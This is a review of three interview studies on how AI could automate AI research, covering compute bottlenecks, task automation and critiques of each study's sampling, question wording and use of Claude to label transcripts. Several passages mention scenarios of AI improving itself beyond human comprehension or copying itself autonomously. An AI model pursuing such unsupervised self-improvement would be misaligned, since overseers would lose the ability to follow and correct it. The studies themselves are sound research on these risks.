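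Greenblatt and Lifland instead start by imagining a company with less labour. It has the same total compute as a normal AI company but a fifth of the staff, nobody of above-average ability, and only one week to work for every year the normal company has. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that the normal company could match the smaller company's progress in a tenth of the time or less. If removing labour slows progress that much, adding a lot of it should speed progress up considerably, unless today's companies happen to be at the point where extra labour stops being useful. For a company with 50 times the staff, all of them world-class and working 50 times as fast, his best guess is that algorithms would improve about 20 times faster. This matches the top of the interview range, but his scenario has more labour and better researchers than the interview scenario.

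A sceptic can answer that the two changes needn't be symmetrical. A wheat farm would produce much less with a hundredth of its water, but not much more with a hundred times as much. Greenblatt replies that AI research kept advancing while its compute grew more than ten-million-fold from 2012 to 2025, so it seems unlikely that the research only works within a narrow balance of labour and compute. He admits that settling this would require experiments.

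### Where the five disagreed

In their answers to the fourth question, the five researchers rated the ways around the bottleneck differently. The figures are for the experimental part of a project, except those marked "overall", which cover the whole project.

| Measure | Researcher 1 | Researcher 2 | Researcher 3 | Researcher 4 | Researcher 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bugs | 30% | 1.5 to 2 times | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 5 times | 5% |
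| Better-designed experiments | 15% | Less than removing bugs | 2 to 4 times | 2 to 5 times | 10% to 15% |
| Smaller experiments where possible | 5% | More than removing bugs | 10 times | "massively speeds things up" | 15% to 20% |
| Better allocation of resources | 20% overall | About as much as removing bugs | 10 to 100 times overall | "Doesn't matter very much" | 5% overall |

Researcher 2 also named four technical improvements worth a factor of two each: mixed-precision training and changes to model architecture, data selection and optimizers. Mixed-precision training saves compute by doing some calculations with fewer digits, and optimizers are the procedures that adjust a model during training.

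These numbers don't always fit with the same person's other answers. Researcher 5's four gains multiply to about 1.5 at most, but researcher 5 expected overall progress to be 3 to 10 times faster. Researcher 3 thought better allocation alone could speed up a whole project 10 to 100 times, but conservatively estimated a speed-up of 8 to 11 times for everything together. The gains may overlap, and much of researcher 5's speed-up may come from things not on the list. The researchers were also asked for numbers on the spot and probably didn't check them against each other, so their explanations are likely more reliable than their figures.

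Some of the disagreement about **bugs** may be about what the word means. A coding error is clearly a bug, but the word might also cover an experiment that runs perfectly and turns out to have been designed around a misguided question. One researcher thought that avoiding these subtler mistakes would save a lot of time. Ordinary coding errors matter less at the largest scales, because teams usually catch them in smaller trial runs. However, reinforcement learning experiments, in which a model learns from rewards, have more coding errors than most.

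The dispute about experiment design is more substantial. One researcher argued that many people are already very good at choosing experiments, that noise in the results limits how good anyone can become, and that past experiments offer little guidance about what to try next. One participant said near-optimal design "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do". Others argued that the copies could read the entire research literature, and that a few experiments are probably worth far more than the rest, so choosing more of those would help enormously.

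Later evidence gives some support to the second group. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were better than human experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas would succeed. In *TasteVal* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 directed experiments at three levels of reasoning effort. In a fourth setting, it had to keep working between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) or the current experiment had finished. The more the model wrote, the better it used the available compute. This is direct evidence that extra thinking can partly make up for scarce compute, but it covers only four settings of one model, and nobody knows whether the gains would continue up to 900 times the labour.

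**Small experiments** may be the most important of the four, because they take little compute and coding time often limits how many can be run. Faster coding would allow far more of them. But some methods work only at large scale. One researcher's example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. A company that tested it only on small models could have discarded one of the most useful techniques in the field.

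A University of Chicago team examined this problem in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, using past research and small tests of its own. The team found that the largest algorithmic advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Davidson has a reasonable counterargument in Forethought's research note on compute bottlenecks. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of experiments near that size has fallen over the past decade. If progress depended on such experiments, it should have slowed, and in his view it hasn't. Both claims can be true if researchers can make most improvements on small models but need large ones for the few that matter most.

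Opinion was most divided on **allocating resources**. One view was that companies already use their chips very efficiently, especially for large experiments. But one researcher expected large gains from fixing common problems in big organisations, such as teams pursuing projects of doubtful value and executives who become information bottlenecks. Copies of a single model might coordinate much better than people. The same researcher, however, suspected that most progress comes from exceptional experiments that companies already run despite these problems.

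### Ways to improve AI with little compute

Some answers to the last part of the fourth question largely avoid the compute bottleneck. One researcher mentioned prompting and scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. Fine-tuning, or additional training for a particular purpose, also uses a small fraction of a company's compute, and this researcher thought a lack of skilled people limits it more than a lack of chips does.

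Another participant had the more radical idea of using most of the copies to write training data. The company would organise them into a kind of bureaucracy that produces better work than any single copy could, then train the next model to imitate the group's work. The new models would form a better group, whose output would train the model after that. This idea comes closer than anything else in the interviews to describing recursive self-improvement step by step. It depends on each group being clearly better than its members, and on the next model learning to match the group.

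### Limits of the study

Forethought's interviewers found all five people through their own professional networks and think the answers best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress over the next decade. Even in this group, one person thought that 900 times as much labour would make progress over the next three years only one and a half times as fast, though a sample of five is too small to show how common that view is.

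The participants objected to parts of the scenario. One thought it highly unlikely that AI researchers would be just like human ones but 30 times faster, since they would probably be much better at some tasks and worse at others. The company might then speed up some projects a lot while tasks the AI systems couldn't do held up others. Some jobs, such as maintaining data centres and meeting investors, might not be automated immediately.

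The assumption that compute grows at a fixed rate is also questionable. One researcher expected companies to put some of their AI workers into profitable jobs and spend the income on chips. The AI workers could also help design better chips. This would ease the bottleneck, though probably slowly, because factories take time to build. Another researcher pointed to fields such as robotics, where progress needs data from the physical world and more thinking doesn't make the experiments run faster. AI workers might be most useful there for designing laboratories that produce results more quickly.

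Several participants also said that the company wouldn't be limited to human-level AI. If its copies made ten years of progress in two, it would presumably replace them with much better systems along the way, and the multiplier could keep rising. The script held the copies at human level and included no questions about what would happen after that.

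## August 2024: eight researchers describe their own work and what AI could take over

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports one-hour interviews with eight researchers and engineers. David Owen of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, asked which parts of a researcher's job AI could take over, and how soon. This is an earlier stage than the one in Forethought's interviews, where five researchers had to imagine a company in which AI already did all the work. The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, paid for Owen's study. According to AISI's *Cross-post*, it wanted to explore researchers' differing predictions and collect their ideas for evaluating the relevant AI capabilities.

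In the survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents' predictions for when AI research would be automated ranged from years to centuries away. Owen hoped to learn from longer conversations why they differed.

### Who the eight were

Owen invited people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences or had similar experience. He looked for those who had invented architectures or algorithms, improved models after their main training, or helped develop large models. He found them through recent papers, professional contacts and referrals, so the sampling was purposive with some snowballing.

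Four of the eight researchers had experience developing large language models at frontier labs or for leading open-source projects. Three of them worked mainly on training, and the other evaluated finished models. The remaining four worked on post-training improvements, architectures and algorithms, or interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Only three of the eight worked, or had recently worked, at large industry labs. Two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students, and one had joined a start-up after a PhD.

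### Why the interview began with a working day

After a five-minute introduction, participants spent 10 to 20 minutes describing a typical day and their main tasks. They then had 10 to 20 minutes for predictions about the next five years, 20 to 40 for two concrete test tasks, and 5 to 20 for testing AI systems in general. These times add up to between 50 and 105 minutes, so in a one-hour interview most parts must have run close to their minimum. Some of the five-year predictions probably came from little more than ten minutes of discussion.

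Owen left predictions until later because he first wanted the researchers' own descriptions of their work, so that he could see where automation would make a difference to it. Economists who study automation find that it happens task by task, so a job can change a lot while some of its tasks stay the same. Earlier studies had mostly rated tasks against lists that the analysts had written themselves.

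It also let him compare participants' predictions with their accounts of how they spent their time. Two participants expected AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, to implement and run experiments from plain-language instructions. Owen inferred from their later accounts that this could automate half or more of their work.

### A map of AI research

The participants described a loop in which a researcher forms a hypothesis, designs an experiment, runs it, analyses the results and starts again. Owen took this outline from earlier work on testing AI agents and added participants' examples. The table gives his overall assessment of each task.

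| Area | Task | Ease of automation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating hypotheses | High-level planning: choosing a research direction | Harder | Needs deep reasoning and new ideas |
| Creating hypotheses | Detailed planning: turning an idea into experiments | Unclear | Participants disagreed about how formulaic it is |
| Designing experiments | Prototype engineering: building a first working version | Easier | Coding assistants will probably keep improving |
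| Designing experiments | Performance engineering: making existing code faster or cheaper to run | Unclear | Opinions differed on AI's reasoning and reliability |
| Designing experiments | Debugging | Easier | Fixes are easier to check, and even simple ones help |
| Running experiments | Organising training across many machines | Unclear | Training data leaves out much of the necessary detail |
| Running experiments | Monitoring training runs | Easier | The work is often repetitive |
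| Analysing results | Interpreting results and finding their causes | Harder | Needs deep reasoning in new situations and high reliability |

The last two of the six areas are communication and studying other people's work, though Owen didn't rate either. Six participants stressed communication, mostly meaning informal talk with collaborators. Seven mentioned studying other work, usually in a literature review at the start of a project. One participant pointed out that few people seem to be trying to build an automated manager.

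The tasks are less separate than they look in the table. A researcher who finds a bug has to guess its cause and design a small experiment to test the guess, which repeats the whole research loop on a smaller scale. So debugging, one of the easier tasks to automate, includes some hypothesis-making, one of the harder ones.

The map also depends on who was interviewed. Only two participants distinguished organising training runs from monitoring them, and one of the two kept a big spreadsheet just to schedule experiments. Participants who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them as a task. A study that left out large-scale developers could easily have missed this part of the job.

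Six participants emphasised that planning is important. One explained that if you choose an uninteresting or unimportant topic, the rest of the project will be uninteresting or unimportant too. But planning seems to take little time, at least as a separate activity. All eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming, and one estimated that a fairly complex training method would need about five rounds of debugging.

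Projects could go much faster if automation left people with only the planning. But Owen couldn't determine how long planning takes, because it overlaps with reading and designing experiments. Two participants also thought that researchers need to know the details of an implementation. Participant 8 argued that writing new code yourself and keeping track of each decision are part of doing good research. If so, automating the engineering would also remove some of the thinking that makes planning productive.

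### The next five years

Owen sorted the participants' outlooks into three groups. Two people were pessimistic, expecting AI to help with the easier software engineering but not much with research. Participant 1 wanted AI that could extract simple truths from messy data, and said that "next token prediction seems a far cry away from that behavior". (Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token.)

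Four researchers were somewhat optimistic. They thought assistants would keep improving and be useful in research, but would fully automate few tasks. Participant 4 said, "I think it's mainly about acceleration of the code".

The other two were extremely optimistic and expected full automation of many tasks. Participant 7 said "Humans will just be talking in natural language to this huge model", and thought the model would manage the code, run the experiments and perhaps oversee the next training run. Owen (2024) calls what they predicted "meaningful AI self-improvement" in his shorter write-up, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. The question guide didn't cover whether the improvement would compound.

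On the pessimistic side, Owen writes that Participant 1 gave a 20% to 50% productivity gain as an "extremely optimistic upper bound". The participant's own words were milder, "pretty optimistic", and the estimate covered only AI that assists a human. The participant distinguished this from AI that replaces human labour, and thought capable agents might bring a sudden, substantial acceleration, though not in the near future.

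All eight expected automation in these five years to centre on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on creating hypotheses or analysing results. The same division appears in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), where agents did all the engineering for two unpublished papers but made no substantial progress on the research questions.

### Five obstacles

Participants named five things that AI systems would have to get better at. For each one, Owen recorded how many of the participants who raised it expected substantial improvement within five years.

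| Obstacle | Raised by | Of these, expected substantial improvement | A participant's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 4 | 2 | An agent reports that a method failed, and nobody knows whether the idea or the agent's code was at fault |
| Open-ended planning | 4 | 2 | Raising a model's score from 75% to 80% without being told how |
| Long-context reasoning | 3 | 1 | Making good use of a whole code repository, not just loading it |
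| Deep reasoning | 2 | 0 | Designing code that suits both deep learning and the hardware |
| Novelty | 2 | 0 | Finding training methods that work only at very large scale |

The last two rows fit the map, because deep reasoning and novelty matter most for creating hypotheses and analysing results. But each row is based on only two people's opinions.

Reliability matters even for the easier tasks. All four participants who raised it said that someone has to check an unreliable system's work, and slow checking could use up the time the system saves. Participant 2 had already found that AI-written code caused errors that took time to debug, and that AI systems explained their code less well than human engineers do.

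Some tasks would be novel to a model trained on published text, partly because little of the knowledge they require has been published. Participant 5 spent much of their time dealing with faults in large computing clusters, which researchers don't usually describe in their papers. Participant 1 had to reverse-engineer the design of AI chips to write faster code for them.

Three participants also thought that limited compute could delay automation even after AI systems were good enough to do the work. Agents may need a lot of compute, especially if they run their own experiments, and companies might prefer to use their spare compute for experiments and larger models. Forethought's scenario had assumed that compute would not cause this delay.

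### Two test tasks

For the second half of the interview, Owen chose two tasks from tests that other researchers were still developing for AI agents. The tasks were too hard for the AI systems of 2024 but much easier than an unsolved research problem. They were closer to real research than the data-science competitions that many tests relied on.

The first task was to implement sparse attention. Attention in a transformer compares each token with the others, and sparse attention saves compute by skipping many of these comparisons. The agent gets the code and trained weights of existing models. It has to replace their normal attention with a sparse version, fine-tune the modified models and measure their performance.

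The second was to find and fix a bug in code that uses CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its graphics chips. A chip can process several queues of operations, called streams, at the same time. A concurrency error can occur when, for instance, one stream reads data before another has finished writing it. Such bugs can be hard to find because they may appear in one run but not the next.

Owen then asked how much of the participants' time AI could save if it automated tasks like these. He also asked for concrete examples and asked whether an AI system that solved the test could do the corresponding real work.

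The interviewer stipulates that the AI can do the task, so the answer has to be about usefulness. A researcher who answers a general question about automation by saying AI won't help much could mean either that it won't be good enough or that it won't be useful even if it is.

Five of the eight researchers thought that an agent able to implement and run well-defined experiments would significantly accelerate AI R&D, and three thought it would do little. Participant 4, who had once spent at least a month implementing different versions of sparse attention, said it would automate 60% of their time. Participant 8 expected it to save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Six researchers thought that an agent able to debug would significantly accelerate AI R&D, and two thought it would do little.

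Most participants were reluctant to estimate how much time they spent debugging. Participant 3 said it might take up about 70% of coding time, if everything after the first failure counts. Participant 4's 60% was a share of all working time, so the two figures aren't comparable. If participant 3 spent half the week coding, for example, debugging would take up about 35% of the week.

The sceptics mostly objected that the tasks were too easy. Participant 8 said that the implementation wasn't very complex, and that fixing bugs that produce wrong results without an error message would be more valuable. Participant 5 thought that help with simple errors would still be useful, because those errors slow people down.

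Participant 7 noticed that "well-defined" is ambiguous. An experiment might be well defined because the AI has seen similar ones in training, or because somebody has given it the documentation that a human researcher would get. An agent that needed to have seen similar experiments would be much less useful, since new research rarely has close precedents. Participants may well have had different agents in mind, which could explain part of the gap between the answers of 60% and a few hours.

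### Agreement on the tasks, disagreement about their value

The two extreme optimists expected AI agents to solve the test tasks within five years and thought this would save a great deal of work. The four in the middle agreed that such agents would be valuable but doubted that they would arrive so soon. The two pessimists thought that solving these tasks might not speed up research much.

In the shorter write-up, Owen mainly concludes that researchers disagree about when AI will automate engineering, not about which tasks matter. This describes the first six well. The pessimists also expected AI to automate engineering first, but thought only automating harder, more open-ended engineering would make much difference. In the full report, Owen points out that they could share everyone else's expectations of AI capabilities and still be pessimistic about automation. That may be too generous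 a reading of participant 1, who also thought AI was far from capable of the reasoning needed for some CUDA work.

The groups should therefore respond differently to new evidence. If an agent passed the sparse-attention test, the middle four would have a strong reason to predict earlier dates, but the pessimists could fairly answer that they never thought the test was important. They would give more weight to evidence that researchers were getting more done.

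The participants suggested similar tests of their own. Five suggested measuring how much AI tools increase researchers' productivity, and the pessimists were the most emphatic about this. The extreme optimists preferred to test agents working alone. Others wanted tests of tedious work, such as watching over training runs, or of open-ended work, such as improving a model when nothing is obviously wrong with it. Participant 5 suggested dividing the sparse-attention task into about 15 steps and scoring each one, which would show progress long before an agent could finish the whole task.

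### From saved hours to faster progress

The percentages are the weakest part of the study. Participants estimated from memory how they spend their time, then guessed how much of it a hypothetical AI system would save. Most stressed that they had little confidence in their predictions and were describing only the most likely scenario. Owen calls the time estimates approximate and speculative.

Experienced programmers can be wrong even about whether the AI tools they use speed them up or slow them down. In METR's randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. They forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but it made them 19% slower. Owen's question assumes agents that can do the work, so the trial doesn't show that those agents would save less time than his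 participants thought.

Owen suggested recording researchers' screens to find out how they spend their time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which roughly follows Owen's breakdown of research work, proposes software that would sort on-screen activity into categories such as coding, designing experiments and meetings. The paper acknowledges that the software would miss time spent thinking about a problem away from the computer. That could include much of the planning, which was the hardest part to measure in the interviews.

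The time AI saves also differs from the value it adds. METR (2026) illustrates this, in a note on task substitution, with an engineer who writes four documents and four pieces of code in an eight-hour day, each taking an hour. If AI halves the coding time, the same work takes six hours, a productivity gain of 33%. If the engineer still codes for four hours, they produce eight pieces of code, and the day's output would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50%. Under the note's simplifying assumptions, the true gain in value lies between the two. Owen asked about time saved on existing work, which corresponds to the lower figure, so even an accurate answer would leave out some of the benefit of choosing different work.

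Asking people about the work they do with AI leads to the opposite error, because they use it for some tasks that would have taken them a long time but aren't very important, such as making an interactive dashboard for their data. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found a median reported speed-up of 3 times but a median gain in value of only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

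When researchers work faster, their company's progress speeds up by less, because it also depends on compute. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who stresses that some of his colleagues disagree with his analysis, cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which, with compute held fixed, the pace of AI R&D is proportional to researchers' speed raised to the power of 0.55. Saving 60% of the time, as participant 4 suggested, would make a researcher 2.5 times as fast. If everyone gained as much, the company's progress would be about 1.7 times as fast (2.5^0.55). If participant 8's "hours or days" meant three days in a project of 60 working days, the company's progress would be about 3% faster.

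## August and September 2025: how 25 researchers were chosen and questioned

A year after Owen's interviews, Severin Field and colleagues carried out the largest of the three studies. Field interviewed 25 people for 40 to 60 minutes each. The two earlier studies had mostly been about bottlenecks and what AI would be able to do. Field also wanted to know what risks researchers saw in automating their own work, what they thought should be done about those risks, and whether people at AI companies and academics had different views. The ML Alignment and Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors, funded the work.

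### Finding the 25

The team invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed. It found seven of the 25 participants by searching Google Scholar for "recursive self-improvement", "intelligence explosion", "AI automating ML research" and "AI R&D Automation". These seven had written papers that introduced technology for AI-assisted research or argued for or against scenarios of an intelligence explosion. The team found eight more through workshops at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR, on subjects such as AI agents for science and models that improve without human supervision. The other ten were MATS contacts or people whom earlier participants had recommended.

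| Affiliation | People | Roles |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI company | 7 | Research scientists |
| Formerly at a frontier AI company | 4 | Research scientists |
| Academia | 9 | 3 professors, 1 postdoctoral fellow, 5 PhD students |
| Other industry | 3 | 2 research scientists at large technology companies, 1 start-up founder |
| Nonprofit | 2 | 1 forecasting researcher, 1 research scientist |

Field and colleagues call the participants "leading researchers", but the group includes five PhD students, one of them in an adjacent field. More than half of the academics are students, while everyone in the company group is a research scientist, so a difference between academics and company researchers could come from seniority as well as from the employer.

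The search terms find people who thought the subject was worth writing about. That suits a study of reasons, because someone who has never considered an intelligence explosion will have few reasons to give. But although the search would find sceptics who have published critiques, it would miss the many who think the idea is too silly for a paper. The workshops probably helped a bit, since a person can work on self-improving models as an ordinary technical problem and have no view about intelligence explosions.

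Gates had drawn most names at random from conference authors, and later explained that the invitation didn't mention AI safety. The low response rate still biased the sample. In Field's study, the choice of whom to invite could skew the group before anyone replied.

Field asked participants for names of people who might disagree or who "might have thought deeply about this", so a participant could name a thoughtful friend who agreed with them. Field and colleagues give a single total of ten for referrals and MATS contacts, so readers can't tell how many were referred because they might disagree. Contacts from MATS, a safety programme, also seem more likely than most researchers to worry about AI.

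### The fourteen questions

The published guide has 14 questions, paraphrased here.

1. What brought you to your research, and what motivates you?
2. How do you expect AI to speed up AI R&D in the coming years?
3. What will this look like? (Follow-ups covered whether it needs a new kind of AI, how clear the path is, and how confident the participant was.)
4. Have you read *AI 2027*, and how does it compare with what you envision?
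5. How will ASARA change the rate of AI progress? Could there be a feedback loop, with AI systems doing research that makes them better at research?
6. Some thinkers expect an intelligence explosion. Do you, and do you doubt parts of the idea?
7. Which milestones might show that ASARA was causing a rapid acceleration or a paradigm shift?
8. If AI systems could significantly accelerate AI R&D, would organisations release them or keep them internal, and what would they use them for?
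9. Do you and your colleagues discuss this regularly? Are people worried or excited?
10. Does ASARA create new risks or amplify others?
11. How much do these risks worry you compared with other AI risks?
12. How could we reduce them, and might the remedies do more harm than good?
13. Are there "red lines" that we should not cross, or that should trigger a big response from developers or governments?
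14. (Optional) Would a treaty against AI systems copying or improving themselves autonomously be good or bad, and what could go wrong?

Field finished by asking whether he had missed anything and for the names of other researchers. There were at most three or four minutes for each question, and less if the participant digressed.

The second question assumes that AI will accelerate AI research. Field and colleagues say this part of the interview explored whether participants expected automation, but no question on the list asks that directly. Few researchers in 2025 would have disputed that AI would help, though the question does start the conversation from the view of people who expect acceleration.

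*AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI systems begin 2027 doing research tasks under human direction, go on to run whole research programmes, and then learn to improve themselves faster than humans can follow. Field summarised it for anyone who hadn't read it, which gave participants with very different expectations a common scenario to respond to. It also meant that every participant had a detailed intelligence explosion in mind two questions before Field asked whether they expected one. A vivid example can make an outcome seem more likely, but this one is extreme enough that some participants may have used it to present their own views as moderate, so it's hard to know in which direction it biased the answers.

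The phrase "Some thinkers expect an intelligence explosion" is mildly leading, because participants hear that serious people hold the view but not that other serious people reject it. The follow-up about being sceptical of "parts" does invite disagreement, but more partial disagreement than outright rejection. Wording such as "some researchers expect this and others think it very unlikely" would have been more balanced.

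The later questions, by contrast, invited objections. Participants heard that mitigations might cause harm, and then had to say what could go wrong with a treaty. Most clever people can think of something, so some of the doubts about regulation that Field recorded are probably a response to these prompts.

### What the terms meant

Field and colleagues loosened Forethought's definition of ASARA from full automation to a meaningful contribution, so that participants could describe the future they had in mind without the interviewer leading them.

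The loose definition of ASARA made counts of the answers harder to interpret. The coding assistants of 2025 arguably met it already, so two people who said they were worried about ASARA could have meant very different systems, but a total counts them together. The eighth question uses yet another threshold, systems that "significantly accelerate" AI R&D.

The paper gives two definitions of an intelligence explosion. The main table of terms describes AI systems building better AI systems, faster and better each time, resulting in "exponential growth in AI capabilities". The version printed with the sixth question refers to "explosive growth in AI capabilities beyond our comprehension". Both add that the process eventually sustains itself without human intervention. According to Field and colleagues, participants heard the table's definitions when the terms first came up, so it's unclear which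 wording they were responding to.

The same person could easily answer the two versions differently. In Ord's equation, exponential growth is the case where r = 1, and it can be quite slow, so a researcher might expect exponential growth and still think that humans would understand what was happening. The table's version is also not quite consistent, because growth is faster than exponential if each generation arrives sooner than the last and brings at least as large a proportional improvement.

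Neither version mentions a time span, so someone who expected the whole process to take 40 years could have agreed with Field's definition. The AI Impacts survey, by contrast, had specified a tenfold speed-up within five years.

### No dates and no probabilities

None of the 14 questions asks for a year or a probability. Field and colleagues report that participants disagreed about timelines, but this finding must come from dates that participants volunteered or that came up in follow-ups. The guide wouldn't reliably have distinguished someone 90% confident of an intelligence explosion by 2028 from someone 55% confident of one by 2060.

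Not asking participants for probabilities seems like a mistake, given that the seventh question already asked what they expected to see along the way. The shaky estimates in the two earlier interview studies are a reason to leave numbers out, but asking for a probability takes a minute, and readers can score even a bad one once the date has passed.

### One reader's themes

Field drew up the themes alone, from his own reading of the transcripts, and the team reports no check against a second coder.

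Checking the coding needn't have taken long. According to *Practical Strategies for Health Equity Researchers to Enhance Analytic Rigor*, coders usually compare their work on only 10% to 25% of the data, which here would be three to six transcripts. When coders disagree, the cause is often an unclear definition, a missing code or two overlapping codes.

Field's list of milestones has separate codes for "productivity growth" and "productivity uplift", which likely overlap and have three mentions each. A second coder might have merged them into one code with up to six mentions, which would make it the second most common milestone after coding ability.

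Some totals also don't match. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to reserve advanced systems for internal use, but the figure on the same subject shows only half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer expecting this. One passage reports that all but one participant accepted that autonomous improvement is possible, while another reports that two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. These discrepancies may just come from different ways of counting.

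*The Complexity of Procedural Fidelity in Precision Teaching* notes that testing for agreement between coders is discouraged in some kinds of qualitative analysis, such as reflexive thematic analysis. This is a reasonable defence of Field's themes as one informed person's reading, but a weaker defence of a statement that a concern "occurred in 18 transcripts", because a count is only useful if another reader would get roughly the same number.

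Agreement can also be misleading when most people fall into one category. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two coders each decide that 20 of 25 participants see automated research as a severe risk. By chance, they would agree on 68% of the transcripts (0.8² + 0.2²). If they agree on 21 of the 25, or 84%, kappa is only 0.5. In a more extreme case from *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026), raw agreement was 93% and kappa was 0.20. Field and colleagues would have needed to report both raw agreement and kappa.

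### Claude's labels

For the paper's four figures, the team used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort participants into categories; participants did not choose their own. The figures cover whether companies would release ASARA models, how clear the path to ASARA is, how serious the risk is, and whether red lines are a good idea.

Claude received one anonymised transcript per session. In the published example prompt, its task is to find the relevant passages, copy out quotations, choose a code from 0 to 3, where 0 means no clear position, and note whether the position was explicit or only implied. This has some advantages over a tired human reader, because the instructions are the same for every transcript and Claude has no memory of liking or disliking the participant.

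AI models can be decent at coding transcripts by theme. Borse, Subramaniam and Rebello (2025), in *Investigation of the Inter-Rater Reliability between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, compared two OpenAI models' coding of audio transcripts with human coding. After tuning the prompts, they got a kappa above 0.6 on three themes and moderate agreement on a fourth.

Worryingly, the prompt also gave Claude each participant's type of organisation. Claude didn't need this to decide what someone had said, and it could have used it to interpret an ambiguous answer as what a frontier-company employee or an academic would be expected to think.

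There is evidence of this kind of error in older models. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, gave four models 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos, with different party names attached. Adding the Green party's name made the models 46 percentage points more likely to label a statement positive, compared with 22 points for human coders under a similar analysis. The models' shift was 14 points under a more conservative analysis. The names of centrist parties also affected the models but not the humans. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, found that models' errors in labelling interviews with Rohingya refugees varied with the speaker's characteristics.

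Errors that follow affiliation could exaggerate the difference between companies and universities, which is one of the study's main findings, while random errors would mostly blur it. Claude may well have made no errors related to affiliation, since it is a different model and many participants stated their positions plainly. The team could have checked by rerunning the prompts with the organisation type removed or the labels swapped, and counting how many people changed category.

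Comparing Claude with a human coder would also have been useful, though not conclusive. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three people and five AI models code 2,560 messages from teachers. The models agreed with the humans much less than the humans agreed with one another, but an expert who didn't know the source of the codes preferred the humans' and the models' work about equally often. A third person should therefore have settled any disagreement between Claude and the human coder about a participant by reading the transcript and choosing between the two labels without knowing their source.

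The simplest solution was for a person to assign the labels instead of Claude. The four figures needed one label each for 25 participants, or 100 in total, which one person could assign in a few days. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found that 100 human labels often protected better against false positives than far more AI labels, though they were testing statistical hypotheses, which Field and colleagues don't do.

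Outsiders can't easily run any of these checks now. In the consent script, the team promised participants that it would delete even the anonymised transcripts once the research was complete. Gates, by contrast, published 83 transcripts.

### Protecting the participants

That promise made sense because employees who break confidentiality or criticise their company may damage their careers. Participants could withdraw or change their answers for 48 hours, and they could review their quotations before publication. These options probably persuaded some people to take part, but they also let participants tone down their most candid remarks. Field and colleagues don't report whether anyone did.

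To remove identifying details, the team followed *Anonymising interview data* by Saunders, Kitzinger and Kitzinger (2015). The three had interviewed relatives of people with severe brain injuries and had tried to protect the families while keeping the detail that made the interviews worth reading. Field faced the same trade-off in a much smaller professional community.

Company staff are fairly hard to identify from the main table, because it lists all 11 current and former employees under the same job title. The start-up founder and the nonprofit forecasting researcher are easier to identify, because each is the only one on the list. An appendix describes some participants more specifically and names one participant's university. Each participant also keeps the same number throughout, so a reader can collect everything that person said.

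*Ethical challenges in qualitative sociology*, a literature review, points out that members of an organisation can identify one another more easily than outsiders can. An unusual argument about research taste may be enough for colleagues to recognise an interviewee if they have heard that person make it before.

AI also makes it easier for strangers to identify interviewees. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with a public set of 125 anonymised interviews with scientists. Of the 24 interviews that mentioned a publication, AI-assisted searching matched six to the actual paper with high confidence. Field and colleagues published only excerpts, not full transcripts like these, so their participants are safer, but the result is still a strong argument for deleting the unpublished parts of the transcripts.

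They could have published less about each person without losing much. *Expatriate Nurses' Experiences of Psychological Safety and Cultural Adaptation*, an interview study of 17 nurses in Saudi Arabia, reports background details only for the group, never beside a participant's number. Field's comparisons depend on the type of organisation but not the job title, so "academia" could have replaced "postdoctoral fellow".

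### The reply on representativeness

Field and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't sample at random and that the answers reflect views at one moment. They say they make no definitive claims about a consensus among AI researchers. They wanted to learn why people expected particular outcomes and why a mitigation might succeed or backfire.

The reply works for the reasons participants gave, because a good argument about compute is just as good if only one of them made it. It works less well for the numbers. The abstract reports that 20 of 25 researchers named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and most readers will take that as a finding about AI researchers in general.

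In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) writes that researchers at top AI companies worry about automating their own jobs "above all others". He had interviewed seven current employees of those companies. In a talk on automated AI research, Lermen described the 20 of 25 researchers only as people "from labs and academia".

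## What the 25 researchers said

Field's participants mostly agreed about the next few years and split over what would follow. Seventeen of the 25 described roughly the same path, on which AI gets very good at coding, then needs less supervision, and eventually makes scientific discoveries of its own. Field and colleagues divide this path into three stages:

1. AI tools speed up human researchers, who still have to supervise them.
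2. AI systems handle parts of a research project alone while people set the direction.
3. AI systems carry out whole cycles of research without people.

The first two stages overlap. Field and colleagues illustrate both with remarks by Participant 7, who expected a coding assistant that would "add 5x" to their speed in the first stage and one that would make them three to five times as fast in the second. Both remarks are about coding tools, and the speed-up is no bigger in the second stage than in the first. The stages are probably a simplified version of what participants described less neatly and in different ways.

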